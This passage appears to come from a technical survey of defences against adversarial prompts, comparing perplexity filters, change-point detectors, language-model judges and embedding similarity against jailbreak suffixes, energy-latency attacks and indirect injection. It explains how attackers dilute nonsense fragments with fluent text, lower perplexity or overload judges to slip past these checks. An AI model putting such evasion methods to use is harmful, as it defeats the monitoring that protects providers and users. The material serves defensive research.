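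Alon and Kamfonas then trained a classifier on the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens, and F2 rose to 94.2. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, and its F2 score implies only one or two false alarms. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like ordinary text.

Length helped because the benign prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short, often just a word or phrase, while each GCG prompt contained a complete request plus a suffix. A high-perplexity prompt was therefore suspicious if it was long and probably harmless if it was short. This rule suits the attack that Alon and Kamfonas tested, but it could let EOGen attacks through, because an EOGen fragment sent alone is about as short as the odd benign prompts that the classifier learned to accept. A classifier for energy-latency attacks would need to be trained on examples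 of them, and length might be a much less useful feature.

### How fluent text dilutes a fragment

Perplexity is based on an average, so fluent text around a nonsense fragment brings the score back toward normal. Suppose a prompt has 200 fluent tokens with a surprise of 3 nats each, and an attacker adds 6 nonsense tokens with 11 nats each. The total surprise is 600 + 66 = 666 nats over 206 tokens, so the average rises only from 3 to about 3.23 nats.

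| Text that the filter scores | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fluent tokens alone | 3.00 | 20 |
| 200 fluent tokens and 6 nonsense tokens | 3.23 | 25 |
| Ten-token window with all 6 nonsense tokens | 7.80 | 2,440 |
| Ten-token window with 3 of the nonsense tokens | 5.40 | 221 |

Perplexity for the whole prompt rises from about 20 to 25, a difference that could easily come from an unusual name or a change of subject. In general, if fluent tokens have an average surprise of *a* and nonsense tokens have an average surprise of *b*, then

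log PPL = a + (b − a) × (nonsense tokens / all tokens)

The attacker can reduce the second term as far as necessary by adding fluent text. With 20 fluent tokens, the same fragment gives a perplexity of about 127. With 2,000, it gives 20.6, which is too close to 20 for any usable threshold to separate the two. The calculation assumes that the fragment does not change how predictable the surrounding text is. In practice, it probably makes the first few fluent tokens after it harder to predict, which would help the defender slightly.

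*Someone Hid It* (2026) found this kind of dilution in documents. It describes an attack on search systems that use language models, in which the attacker adds text to a document. The added text raised the perplexity of every attacked document, but none scored above the highest-perplexity natural document in its collection, and most ranked outside the top 100 in collections of around 50,000. A filter that discarded the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would have lost 100 natural ones and still missed most of the attacks.

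Windowed perplexity avoids most of the dilution. The filter cuts the prompt into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each, and uses the highest score. A ten-token window that holds the whole fragment and four fluent tokens has a perplexity of about 2,440, almost a hundred times the score for the whole prompt. Adding more fluent text outside the window doesn't change this figure.

But if a boundary between two windows splits the fragment in half, each window contains three nonsense tokens and scores only 221. Overlapping windows avoid this because one of them will contain the whole fragment, but they also produce more scores that could cause a false alarm.

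### What windows cost in false alarms

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared whole-prompt and windowed filters on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Each model computed the perplexity of its own prompts. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in plain language with no suffix attached. They used the same rule for the windowed filter, with windows of ten tokens.

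The windowed filter caught every GCG attack, and the whole-prompt filter missed only 1%, on one model. These prompts combined natural text with nonsense, but each had only a short request before a 20-token suffix, so there was little fluent text to offset the suffix's high perplexity.

The filters did worse on benign prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16.2% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one benign prompt in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead. They based the threshold on AdvBench requests, which are much more uniform than AlpacaEval instructions, and this probably contributed to the problem.

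A windowed filter also makes more false alarms on long prompts, because each window is another chance for one. If each window has a false-alarm rate *q* and the windows are independent, a benign prompt with *m* windows triggers the filter with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

With *q* at 0.1%, a prompt of 20 windows triggers a false alarm about 2% of the time, and a prompt of 2,000 windows about 86% of the time. At ten tokens per window, these prompts would be 200 and 20,000 tokens long. The second might be a report that a user has pasted in for a summary. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% for a prompt that long, the filter would need a per-window rate of about 1 in 200,000. That would require a higher threshold, and the filter could then miss a weak fragment.

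Windows in real prompts are not independent. A prompt full of code has many surprising windows, while a plain letter may have none. Because of this clustering, fewer prompts trigger an alarm than the formula predicts for the same average rate per window, but the alarms fall repeatedly on the same users. A filter with a low overall false-alarm rate may reject much of what programmers send while rarely rejecting English prose.

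A defender can reduce the problem by setting separate thresholds for short and long prompts, each applied to the highest window score in the prompt. This requires benign samples of every length and lowers recall on long prompts, where an attacker has the most room to hide a fragment.

### Why code, web addresses and rare languages look like nonsense

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how easily perplexity rises. GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of about 137 to "This film is good" and 237 to "This film is bad", but 1,045 to "This film is goodd". One typo in a four-word sentence is therefore enough to exceed the best plain threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found for the same model. Short prompts and short windows both have this weakness because they contain few other tokens to average out the error.

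Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores mainly on short benign prompts that included words from other languages, mathematical expressions, code, misspellings or irregular symbols. In all of these, the next token is hard to predict from the ones before it. For example, a programmer can give a variable almost any name, and a calculation could usually have used different numbers.

Web addresses are especially hard to handle because they often contain random identifiers. If a token consists of three random lower-case letters, there are 26³ = 17,576 equally likely possibilities, so its average surprise would be 9.8 nats even under a perfect model. That is not far below the 11 nats of the nonsense tokens in the example above. A better scoring model can learn the conventions of code or the grammar of a language, but it cannot predict random characters.

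Rare languages, by contrast, raise alarms because the scoring model has seen little text in them and predicts even simple sentences badly. A model with broader training would help here. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that people had selected for quality, so it predicts text poorly in languages that were scarce on those pages. The early false-alarm figures may therefore overstate the problem for a service with a newer scoring model, at least for code and the more common languages.

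Another kind of filter needs less computation because it doesn't use a scoring model. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. Encoded or scrambled text splits into many short tokens, so its ratio is low. The ratio is 1 for the malicious version of Shumailov and colleagues' 16-character word, compared with 4 for the correct spelling. The test is useful for random characters, but it should be nearly useless against nonsense made of common English words. Averaging over the whole prompt would also dilute the effect of a short fragment, as it does with perplexity.

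### Google's test on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report published in May 2025, Shi, Lin and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on attacks hidden in a larger text. In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini to do something with their email, and one of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to send private information elsewhere. The tests did not measure energy use or long answers, but they are relevant to mixed prompts because the attack text sits inside ordinary material that the user wants the model to read.

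The filter flagged prompts in which perplexity rose sharply over part of the text, and the researchers set its threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 68.75% of Beam Search attacks, which add unreadable strings of tokens, on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught none of the attacks from Actor Critic or TAP, two methods that produce readable instructions.

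These figures are a more realistic guide than the near-perfect results for bare nonsense, because the threshold had to allow for the natural variation in emails. Even so, if only one prompt in a thousand were a Beam Search attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 14 false alarms for every attack caught. The attackers in this test also did not try to avoid the filter.

### Locating the fragment

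A windowed filter locates a nonsense fragment only roughly, and its result depends on where the windows begin. Two newer methods use token order to find where the nonsense starts. A defender who knows where it starts could cut it out and answer the rest of the request, or at least show a reviewer why the prompt looked suspicious.

Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, a method from 2023, give every token a label *c*, which is 1 for nonsense and 0 for ordinary text. For each token, they compare the probability *p₀* from a small language model with the probability *p₁* that it would have if someone had picked it at random from a fixed set of printable tokens. They then choose the labels that minimise

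−Σ [(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

The first sum favours the label that explains each token better. The second adds a penalty λ every time the label changes, so the method tends to mark continuous stretches and ignore a single rare word in a normal sentence. The constant μ adjusts how readily the method labels tokens as nonsense. A long prompt has too many possible sets of labels to check each one, but dynamic programming finds the best set in time proportional to the prompt's length. A second version of the method gives each token a probability of being nonsense instead of a yes-or-no label.

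Hu and colleagues tested this on 107 GCG suffixes attached to ordinary-language requests. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the method correctly classified every prompt, although it was less accurate on individual tokens. Larger scoring models did not noticeably improve it. The test set was small and uniform, so the perfect score is weak evidence about harder cases. The penalty also makes short fragments harder to detect. A fragment in the middle of a prompt has two boundaries, which add 2λ to the total regardless of its length, and a short fragment has fewer tokens to outweigh that penalty.

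The other method comes from Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, a paper presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They borrow a technique for detecting a lasting change in a stream of measurements. Their detector tracks entropy, the average surprise that the model expects at the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary

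Surprise depends on which token came next, while entropy depends only on how uncertain the model's prediction was. A model generating an answer already computes the necessary probabilities while it processes the prompt, so the detector adds very little computation.

To learn what is normal, the detector uses the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a provider places before each user's message. It takes the median entropy of those instructions and a robust measure of their spread. It then converts the entropy at each token of the user's message to a score *Z*, the number of spreads above or below that median, and keeps a running total:

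W = max(0, previous W + Z)

In ordinary text, positive and negative scores tend to cancel out, so the total keeps returning to zero. After a lasting rise in entropy, the total climbs until it crosses a threshold and sets off an alarm. The detector estimates that the suffix began just after the total was last zero.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed a benchmark on which whole-prompt perplexity could do no better than chance. It has 1,012 jailbreak prompts with suffixes from five attack methods, several of which search for fluent suffixes. They chose the 1,012 benign prompts, half of them from a multilingual set of questions, to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. The table gives F1 scores for the best windowed filter on each model and for the change-point detector.

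| Model | Best windowed filter | Change-point detector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 74 | 82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 74 | 80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 77 | 77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 | 85 |

For comparison, flagging every prompt would have scored 67. The improvement over windows holds on most of the models but is fairly modest. Windows of 20 tokens consistently did worse than shorter ones, because they mixed more benign text with the start of the suffix.

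Most of the gain seems to come from the running total. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the detector on surprise instead of entropy on LLaMA-2-7B, its F1 rose from 82 to 87. They kept entropy for the rest of the paper because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. A defender who cared only about detection might reasonably choose surprise.

The detector located the suffix better than windowed filters did. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, and the rest were benign prompts. It never raised an alarm before the suffix began. For windowed filters, the share with an alarm only inside the suffix was between 17% and 46%. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted windows that straddled the suffix boundary. With ten-token windows, 24% of flagged prompts had an alarm wholly inside the suffix, but another 36% had an alarm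 that began just before the suffix and overlapped it. A defender who wanted only a rough location might accept both.

The same numbers imply that the change-point detector flagged roughly a fifth of the benign prompts at the threshold with the best F1. These prompts were harder than normal traffic, but that rate is still very high for a detector that acts alone. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using it to choose which prompts a second, more compute-intensive model should check.

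The running total may be a disadvantage for short fragments. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report an alarm threshold of 43.9 on LLaMA-2-7B. If every token in a suffix scores 1.5, the total takes 30 tokens to reach that threshold. A six-token fragment would need an average score above 7, starting from zero, which seems unlikely given how far entropy can rise. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would increase false alarms. The method therefore looks better suited to long suffixes than to EOGen fragments. The researchers tested only suffixes and left attacks at the start of a prompt or in retrieved documents to future work.

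### Attackers who keep perplexity low

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter. They changed the GCG search so that it minimised a weighted combination of two quantities:

(1 − α) × jailbreak loss + α × perplexity loss

The weight α sets the search's balance between jailbreaking the model and lowering perplexity, from 0 (jailbreak only) to 1 (perplexity only). At α = 0.1, almost every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The suffixes at that setting worked about as rarely as the same requests with no suffix, so the search could not find text that was both natural and effective.

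With α still at 0.1, suffixes of 10 tokens worked best for the attacker. They succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for 5. They also passed the ten-token windowed filter most often, at 32%, compared with 17% for 20 tokens and 27% for 5. An attacker can therefore gain from adjusting a fragment's length as well as its wording.

Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods might change their conclusion, and these methods largely have. By May 2025, the paper on N-gram perplexity had called low perplexity a de facto constraint on jailbreak attacks. The more fluent attacks in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' benchmark have perplexities that overlap with the range for benign prompts. These attacks are not always good prose, though. In an example on their poster, the suffix looks like pieces of an image link, which many benign prompts contain.

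It is less clear how well this would work for an energy-latency attack. A jailbreak search is designed to make the model begin a particular answer, while EOGen's search rewards long output, and many different fragments might produce enough output and still read naturally enough. Manu and colleagues restrict the search to English words, which makes the fragments somewhat more natural, but a random sequence of common words is still hard to predict.

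Repetitive text may get past the filter more easily. Alon and Kamfonas started each GCG search with a placeholder suffix of 20 exclamation marks. Some of the resulting prompts still contained that placeholder, and all of these had a perplexity below 18, lower than much ordinary prose, because repetition is easy to predict. LoopLLM's suffixes also start from repeated tokens, so any stretches that the search leaves unchanged should have low perplexity. Counting repeated tokens might catch them where a perplexity filter would not.

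### Why the tests miss fluent attack prompts

A fluent attack prompt, such as a request to describe and compare every spoon in a drawer, has no nonsense fragment to detect. Whole-prompt perplexity is low, no window has unusually high perplexity, and the running total in a change-point detector is unlikely to climb. The request takes a lot of computation to answer because it calls for so much work. Perplexity does not measure that work, so a request to describe one spoon would score about the same.

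Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because fluent attack prompts can be more predictable than benign ones. GPT-4o wrote the BenchOverflow prompts, and text from one language model tends to be easy for another to predict. Real users make typing errors, paste code and switch languages, which makes their prompts harder to predict. A threshold low enough to catch the BenchOverflow prompts would probably reject many real users' prompts too.

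## Detectors that judge meaning: language-model judges and text embeddings

A detector has to consider the request in a prompt to recognise a fluent attack. A language-model judge is a separate model that labels the prompt benign or malicious. A faster method turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of known attacks. Either method can catch fluent attacks that a perplexity filter misses. Mixed prompts are harder for both to detect because most of their meaning is benign.

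### From judging harm to judging waste

The approach began as a filter for harmful content. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) let a model answer a prompt, then asked a judge whether the answer contained harmful content. The judge, which could be another copy of the same model, had to reply yes or no. The method needed no training because the judge relied on what it had already learned about the word "harmful".

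They tested this on 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. As judges, both models caught at least 96% of the harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged no benign answers, but Llama 2 flagged many. When the question came before the text, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own benign answers and 80% of GPT-3.5's, including an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. When the question came after the text, the rates fell to 9% and 38%.

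Judging the complete answer is too late to stop an energy-latency attack, which has already succeeded once the model has generated that answer. Sivaroopan and colleagues therefore gave their baseline judge only the prompt, and told it to look for signs of waste, such as a request for many outputs or an emphasis on detailed explanations. They call this baseline the "harm-filter" and credit it to Phute and colleagues, but it checks a different text for a different problem, so its scores are little evidence of how well the original filter works.

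The adapted task is also harder because a judge of waste has to predict how another model will respond to a prompt, whereas harm is usually visible in the answer itself. Even a judge that understood the prompt perfectly could not do this reliably, because the length of the answer varies from one run to the next.

### Why a mixed prompt can mislead a judge

In the earlier request for help with a lunch, the line of unrelated words could easily be a pasting mistake. Real users often send text like this, for example when they copy from a badly scanned document, so a judge that looks for bad intent has little reason to flag the prompt.

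A judge that performs well on jailbreaks may still miss wasteful mixed prompts, in which the readable part is harmless and the suffix is the whole attack. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that models remained good at recognising harmful requests after an attacker attached a nonsense suffix, while commercial content filters and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, failed. But a judge can ignore the suffix of a jailbreak and still reach the right verdict, because the readable part is itself harmful, whereas ignoring the suffix of a wasteful mixed prompt lets the attack through.

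The baseline judge's results are consistent with this. Sivaroopan and colleagues tested it on four attacks, and its F1 score was lowest, at 81, on EOGen prompts, which they class as mixed.

### Searching for better instructions

One fix is to tell the judge to look for nonsense. Sivaroopan and colleagues started with a hand-written instruction to label a prompt malicious if it contained any meaningless phrase, and benign otherwise. This directs the judge to the right part of a mixed prompt, but it also means labeling any prompt with a garbled line malicious, even if that line wouldn't make the target model write more. It also gives the judge no reason to flag a fluent attack prompt.

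They then used an automatic search to find better wording. The judge's weights stayed fixed, and only its instructions changed:

1. A language model, which they call the optimizer, writes a varied set of candidate instructions. It works from a description of the task and some sample prompts.
2. The judge labels a validation set once under each candidate. The F1 score of those labels becomes the candidate's score.
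3. The program randomly selects some of the candidates, giving better ones a higher chance.
4. The program shows the selected instructions to the optimizer, together with their scores and a few examples.
5. The optimizer writes new instructions, and the cycle repeats until the score stops improving or the program reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The chance of selecting a candidate in step 3 is proportional to its score:

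P(i) = Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_M)

If three candidates score 90, 60 and 50, their chances of being selected in a single draw are 45%, 30% and 25%. Poor instructions therefore often survive. This is deliberate, because a poor instruction may contain a useful phrase that the optimizer can combine with a better one. Early rounds favour variety, middle rounds combine the best candidates, and late rounds make small changes to wording. The program records the best instruction found so far, so random selection cannot lose it.

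For EOGen, the search produced an instruction for the judge to decide whether the prompt could make Llama 2 7B write an excessively long answer full of repeated or meaningless syllables. The judge also had to compare the prompt with known attacks and consider its length and any unusual phrasing. Sivaroopan and colleagues report that the search raised F1 on EOGen by about 30 points.

That is a large gain, but the original instruction was only two sentences long, and a person could probably have improved it by hand. They also claim that only a systematic, automated search can reach the best performance, but a comparison with one short instruction cannot establish this. The new instruction also differs from the old one in several ways, so some of the gain may come from telling the judge to use the known attacks rather than from asking about runaway output.

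The instruction that the search found for AutoDoS, the fluent attack from *Crabs*, looks more fragile. It flags prompts that ask for a substantial number of responses, such as seven, and emphasise detailed explanations or examples. It would flag a teacher's request for ten quiz questions with full explanations, but might miss an attacker's request for six very long answers. When the researchers pooled the two attacks, the search found a broader rule that doesn't mention a number. It flags prompts likely to cause excessive output, either by requesting many detailed outputs or through unusually long, repetitive or strange phrasing.

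*PromptOps* (2026), which proposes a way to maintain judges after deployment, points out that most studies of automatic instruction search optimise once against a fixed set of examples. This suits security poorly, because attackers change their prompts in response to the defence. *PromptOps* instead repeats the optimisation as new records accumulate, and Sivaroopan and colleagues repeat theirs when a new type of attack gets through. *PromptOps* also describes HPSS, a method that searches over a judge's criteria, its scoring scale and the order of its instructions. The Llama 2 results suggest that instruction order is worth including in the search.

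### The "detailed solution" false alarm

Sivaroopan and colleagues show how a rule about detail can misclassify a harmless prompt. A user asked for a "detailed solution" to a combinatorics question, a mathematics problem about counting possible arrangements. The baseline judge labelled the prompt malicious because it treated the request for detail as a sign of an attack, but the question was ordinary and would not have wasted much computation.

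Their own judge received the same question together with examples of known attacks, which a similarity search had retrieved from a database, and labelled the question benign. A plausible explanation is that the examples made the rule more concrete, since one mathematics problem with a worked solution looks harmless next to a prompt that demands a long chain of separate tasks. This approach extends an idea from Phute and colleagues, who had suggested giving the judge concrete examples of harm as future work.

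This one case shows that examples can correct a false alarm, but not how often they do. Examples might also cause new false alarms when a benign prompt resembles an attack.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such mistakes happen. It evaluates judges that detect jailbreaks and similar attacks on chatbots run by Singapore's public service. The test used 159 attacks and 770 benign prompts from real traffic, and deliberately included "false positive traps", which are legitimate instructions that sound like attacks. Each judge has to identify the user's underlying request, write a draft verdict and criticise it before giving a final answer.

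With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the judge caught 138 of the 159 attacks. Its precision of 82% implies about 30 false alarms, or 3.9% of the benign prompts. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the judge would raise about 45 false alarms for every attack it caught. The false-alarm rate on everyday traffic is probably lower, because the traps made this test harder. An equivalent test for wasteful prompts would need many legitimate requests for long outputs, such as a full lesson plan or a line-by-line explanation of a program.

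### A 2026 test on wasteful prompts

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on energy-latency attacks against Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. They asked GPT-4o whether each prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning, and also ran a perplexity filter. A prompt counted as detected if either one flagged it. They mainly wanted to show that their own attack, which uses short, fluent puzzles, could escape detection.

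| Prompts | Average output (tokens) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: benign factual questions | 1,394 | 0% |
| AIME 2024: benign competition mathematics | 12,662 | 0% |
| AutoDoS: long fluent requests | 5,477 | 100% |
| Engorgio: nonsense | 199 | 100% |
| ICL: decoy problems hidden in supporting text | 2,556 | 10% |
| CatAttack: a question with a short added trigger | 5,034 | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb: fluent puzzles | 19,698 | 0.2% |

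The two perfect scores, on Engorgio and AutoDoS, are limited evidence of the detector's ability. Engorgio prompts produced an average of only 199 tokens on this model, so the attack was ineffective even without a detector, and the perplexity filter alone may have caught all of those prompts. GPT-4o probably caught the AutoDoS prompts, because perplexity does poorly on fluent text, but they averaged more than 5,000 tokens, which made them unusually easy to spot.

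CatAttack is the closest of these to a mixed prompt in structure, since it attaches a short piece of text to an ordinary question. The combined detector missed more than 97% of CatAttack prompts. However, the added text is readable, so it gives a perplexity filter less signal than a nonsense fragment would.

Even with better instructions, a judge may struggle to tell wasteful prompts from legitimate mathematics problems. The mathematics problems produced more than twice as much output as AutoDoS or CatAttack, so a judge that predicted output length perfectly would flag them before either attack. A prompt is wasteful when nobody needs the answer, and the text may not show whether anyone does. GPT-4o flagged none of the mathematics problems, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

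Liu and colleagues also tested a design similar to the 2023 one, in which GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the answer. It caught 13.3% of AutoDoS attacks and no more than 2% of any other kind. Overthinking is especially hard to spot near the beginning of an answer. GPT-4o, the judge in these tests, is no longer a leading model, so a newer judge with known attacks to compare against might do better.

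### Comparing embeddings

A similarity search can detect attacks without asking a language model to judge the prompt. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The defender collects known attack prompts and stores an embedding of each in a database. The system then embeds every incoming prompt with the same embedding model and flags any that are too similar to a stored attack. To cover a newly discovered attack, the defender only has to add its embedding to the database.

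The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Sivaroopan and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6 after trying 100 validation prompts, because it left a safe margin above the scores of the benign prompts.

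This works best when attackers reword a fluent prompt, since a paraphrase has nearly the same meaning and therefore a similar embedding. Nonsense has no meaning to preserve, so if a new EOGen run finds a fragment with different words, there is no obvious reason for its embedding to be close to that of an older fragment.

Ordinary text can hide even a fragment that is already in the database. Suppose that the fragment and the ordinary part of a prompt have unrelated embeddings, at right angles and of equal length. Suppose also that the embedding of the whole prompt is their weighted average, with weight *w* on the fragment. The similarity between the whole prompt and the stored copy of the fragment is then

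w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

For this to reach 0.6, *w* must be 3/7, or about 43%. If the weights are proportional to the number of tokens, a six-token fragment gives these results:

| Ordinary tokens around the fragment | Weight of the fragment | Similarity to the stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 43% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.29 |
| 200 | 3% | 0.03 |

Eight ordinary tokens bring the similarity down to the threshold, and one more hides the fragment. That is less text than most requests contain.

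Real embeddings are not linear averages, so the 43% is only an illustration. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tried to rebuild document embeddings from weighted sums of their sentence embeddings. The best weights explained about 88% of the variance on average (range 75% to 99%). *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) similarly reports that embeddings often combine by addition, with consistent exceptions. Unrelated texts can also have a similarity above zero. If the two parts in the example had a similarity of 0.2, the fragment would need about 35% of the weight.

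The fragment's position can also affect how much it changes the embedding. Lee and colleagues inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and measured how similar each altered document was to the original. For a placeholder that makes up 20% of the content, the weighted average above predicts a similarity of 0.97. Two of the three types of model they tested came close to this when the placeholder was at the end of a document, at 0.963 and 0.968, but gave only 0.885 and 0.819 when it was at the beginning. For the third type, the placeholder had little effect in either position.

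This is a problem for the defender, because the mixed EOGen prompts and LoopLLM prompts put their fragments at the end. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) found a similar bias in document search. The search-quality score of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 85 to 71 out of 100 when the relevant passage moved from the first 100 characters of a document to beyond the 500th. Sivaroopan and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family, which may well share the bias. Some other embedding models barely had it, so the choice of model could matter.

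BM25, an older search method that matches words instead of meanings, showed no such decline in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*. If a known fragment is made of specific words, searching for those words is probably more reliable than comparing meanings. A detector could also embed each short stretch of the prompt separately, with the same trade-off between dilution and false alarms as windowed perplexity.

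### The judge's own cost, and attacks on it

A judge is a language model, so checking each prompt takes computation. The judge that Sivaroopan and colleagues used, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, took 1.6 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a similarity search. The Gemini judges that Le and colleagues tested took 1.4 to 2 seconds. Two small classifiers took 0.04 seconds, but the better one had an F1 of only 35, compared with 84 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

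These times are short compared with a successful attack, but they add up across all traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a judge that takes 1.6 seconds per prompt spends 1,600 seconds for each attack. The median answer to an EOGen fragment on Phi-3 took 78 seconds, so judging every prompt would save time only if at least one prompt in fifty were an attack. For mixed prompts, which had a median of 24 seconds, the figure would be about one in fifteen. This is only a rough guide, because the measurements come from different hardware and an attack on a large target model would waste more computation. A provider might also accept the extra processing to prevent a sudden stall. But on these figures, it is hard to justify judging every prompt just to save computation.

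An attacker can also target the judge. Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the judge separately from the target model, with a tight limit on its output, since it only has to produce a label. If the judge reaches the limit, the system treats the prompt as suspicious and holds it for later inspection. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that malicious text could make the judges that supervise AI agents run far too long. A hard limit did not solve the problem, because either unreviewed actions went ahead or legitimate work stopped.

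Holding suspicious prompts seems reasonable for a chatbot whose users write their own messages, because the person whose prompt is held is usually the attacker. It works less well when an honest user asks the model to read a document that contains malicious text, because the honest user then gets no answer. A tight limit also leaves less room for reasoning. Le and colleagues' judge must write a draft and a critique before its verdict, and a limit short enough to stop an attack quickly could cut off that work on an ordinary prompt.

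## Ways to combine several signals, and what each costs

A perplexity filter catches most nonsense prompts but misses fluent ones. A judge catches many fluent prompts, but both have trouble with prompts that mix the two. A system that runs both needs a rule for combining their results into one decision. That rule affects which attacks get through, how many honest users get a false alarm, and how much computation the defence takes.

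### Any alarm or every alarm

Under an any-fires rule, the system flags a prompt if at least one detector does. Under an all-fire rule, it flags a prompt only if every detector does. If two detectors make independent errors and have false-alarm rates *a* and *b*, the combined rates are

any-fires: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

all-fire: a × b

With rates of 1% and 2%, the any-fires rule gives 2.98% and the all-fire rule 0.02%. The same formulas work for recall. In this invented example, a perplexity filter and a judge with those false-alarm rates read four kinds of prompt:

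| Prompt | Filter flags | Judge flags | Any-fires rule flags | All-fire rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 95% | 90% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Fluent | 1% | 90% | 90.1% | 0.9% |
| Mixed | 40% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Benign | 1% | 2% | 2.98% | 0.02% |

A nonsense prompt usually triggers both detectors, so either rule catches it. A fluent prompt triggers only the judge, so the all-fire rule misses almost all fluent attacks and does far worse than the judge alone. Each detector has a moderate chance of catching a mixed prompt, and the chance is 70% under the any-fires rule and 20% under the all-fire rule.

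Liu and colleagues, who used an any-fires rule in their test of ReasoningBomb, also give a theoretical reason for combining signals. They measure how far attacks differ from normal traffic with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and show that it splits into two parts:

total difference = difference in prompts + difference in answers, given the prompts

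An ideal detector, which knows both distributions exactly, can therefore detect an attack with either an odd prompt or an odd answer. Real detectors have to estimate the distributions from samples, and they can't check the answer until the model has generated at least some of it.

### What correlated errors change

Detectors rarely make independent errors. Suppose 10% of benign prompts contain code and all the false alarms come from those prompts. The filter flags 10% of them and the judge flags 20%, so the overall rates are still 1% and 2%. If the errors are independent within the code prompts, the any-fires rate is 2.8% and the all-fire rate is 0.2%. Independence across all benign prompts would give 2.98% and 0.02%, so the any-fires rate is slightly lower and the all-fire rate is ten times as high. Whatever the correlation, the any-fires rate is between 2% and 3%, while the all-fire rate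 can be anywhere from zero to 1%. A defender can therefore estimate the any-fires rate from each detector's separate results, but has to measure the all-fire rate on real traffic.

Correlation can also lower recall. A long benign text dilutes the fragment's effect on whole-prompt perplexity and embedding similarity, and can cause a judge to miss it. These detectors will tend to miss the same mixed prompts, so the 70% in the table could fall toward 50%, the judge's recall on its own. A third detector that scores the whole prompt may add very little, while one that scores short stretches probably adds more, because surrounding text does not dilute its score in the same way.

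### What happens when attacks are rare

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 benign prompts, so fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts are attacks. Adding another detector and flagging a prompt when any detector fires lowers that share further. At a false-alarm rate of 2.98%, only one in 300 flagged prompts would be an attack, even with perfect recall.

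Requiring a second detector to agree helps much more. If a detector with 90% recall and an independent false-alarm rate of 2% checks the 10,094 flagged prompts, about 86 attacks and 200 false alarms stay flagged, so about 30% of the prompts still flagged are attacks. If the two detectors' errors are correlated as in the code example, about 2,000 false alarms stay flagged, and attacks make up only 4% of the flagged prompts.

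### Weighing the scores in one classifier

Both rules discard information, because a prompt just below a threshold counts the same as one far below it. A classifier can instead take a weighted sum of the raw scores. Suppose two detectors each give a score from 0 to 1. An any-fires rule flags a prompt if either score reaches 0.8, while a weighted rule flags it if the average reaches 0.45.

| Prompt | Perplexity score | Judge's score | Average | Any-fires rule | Weighted rule |
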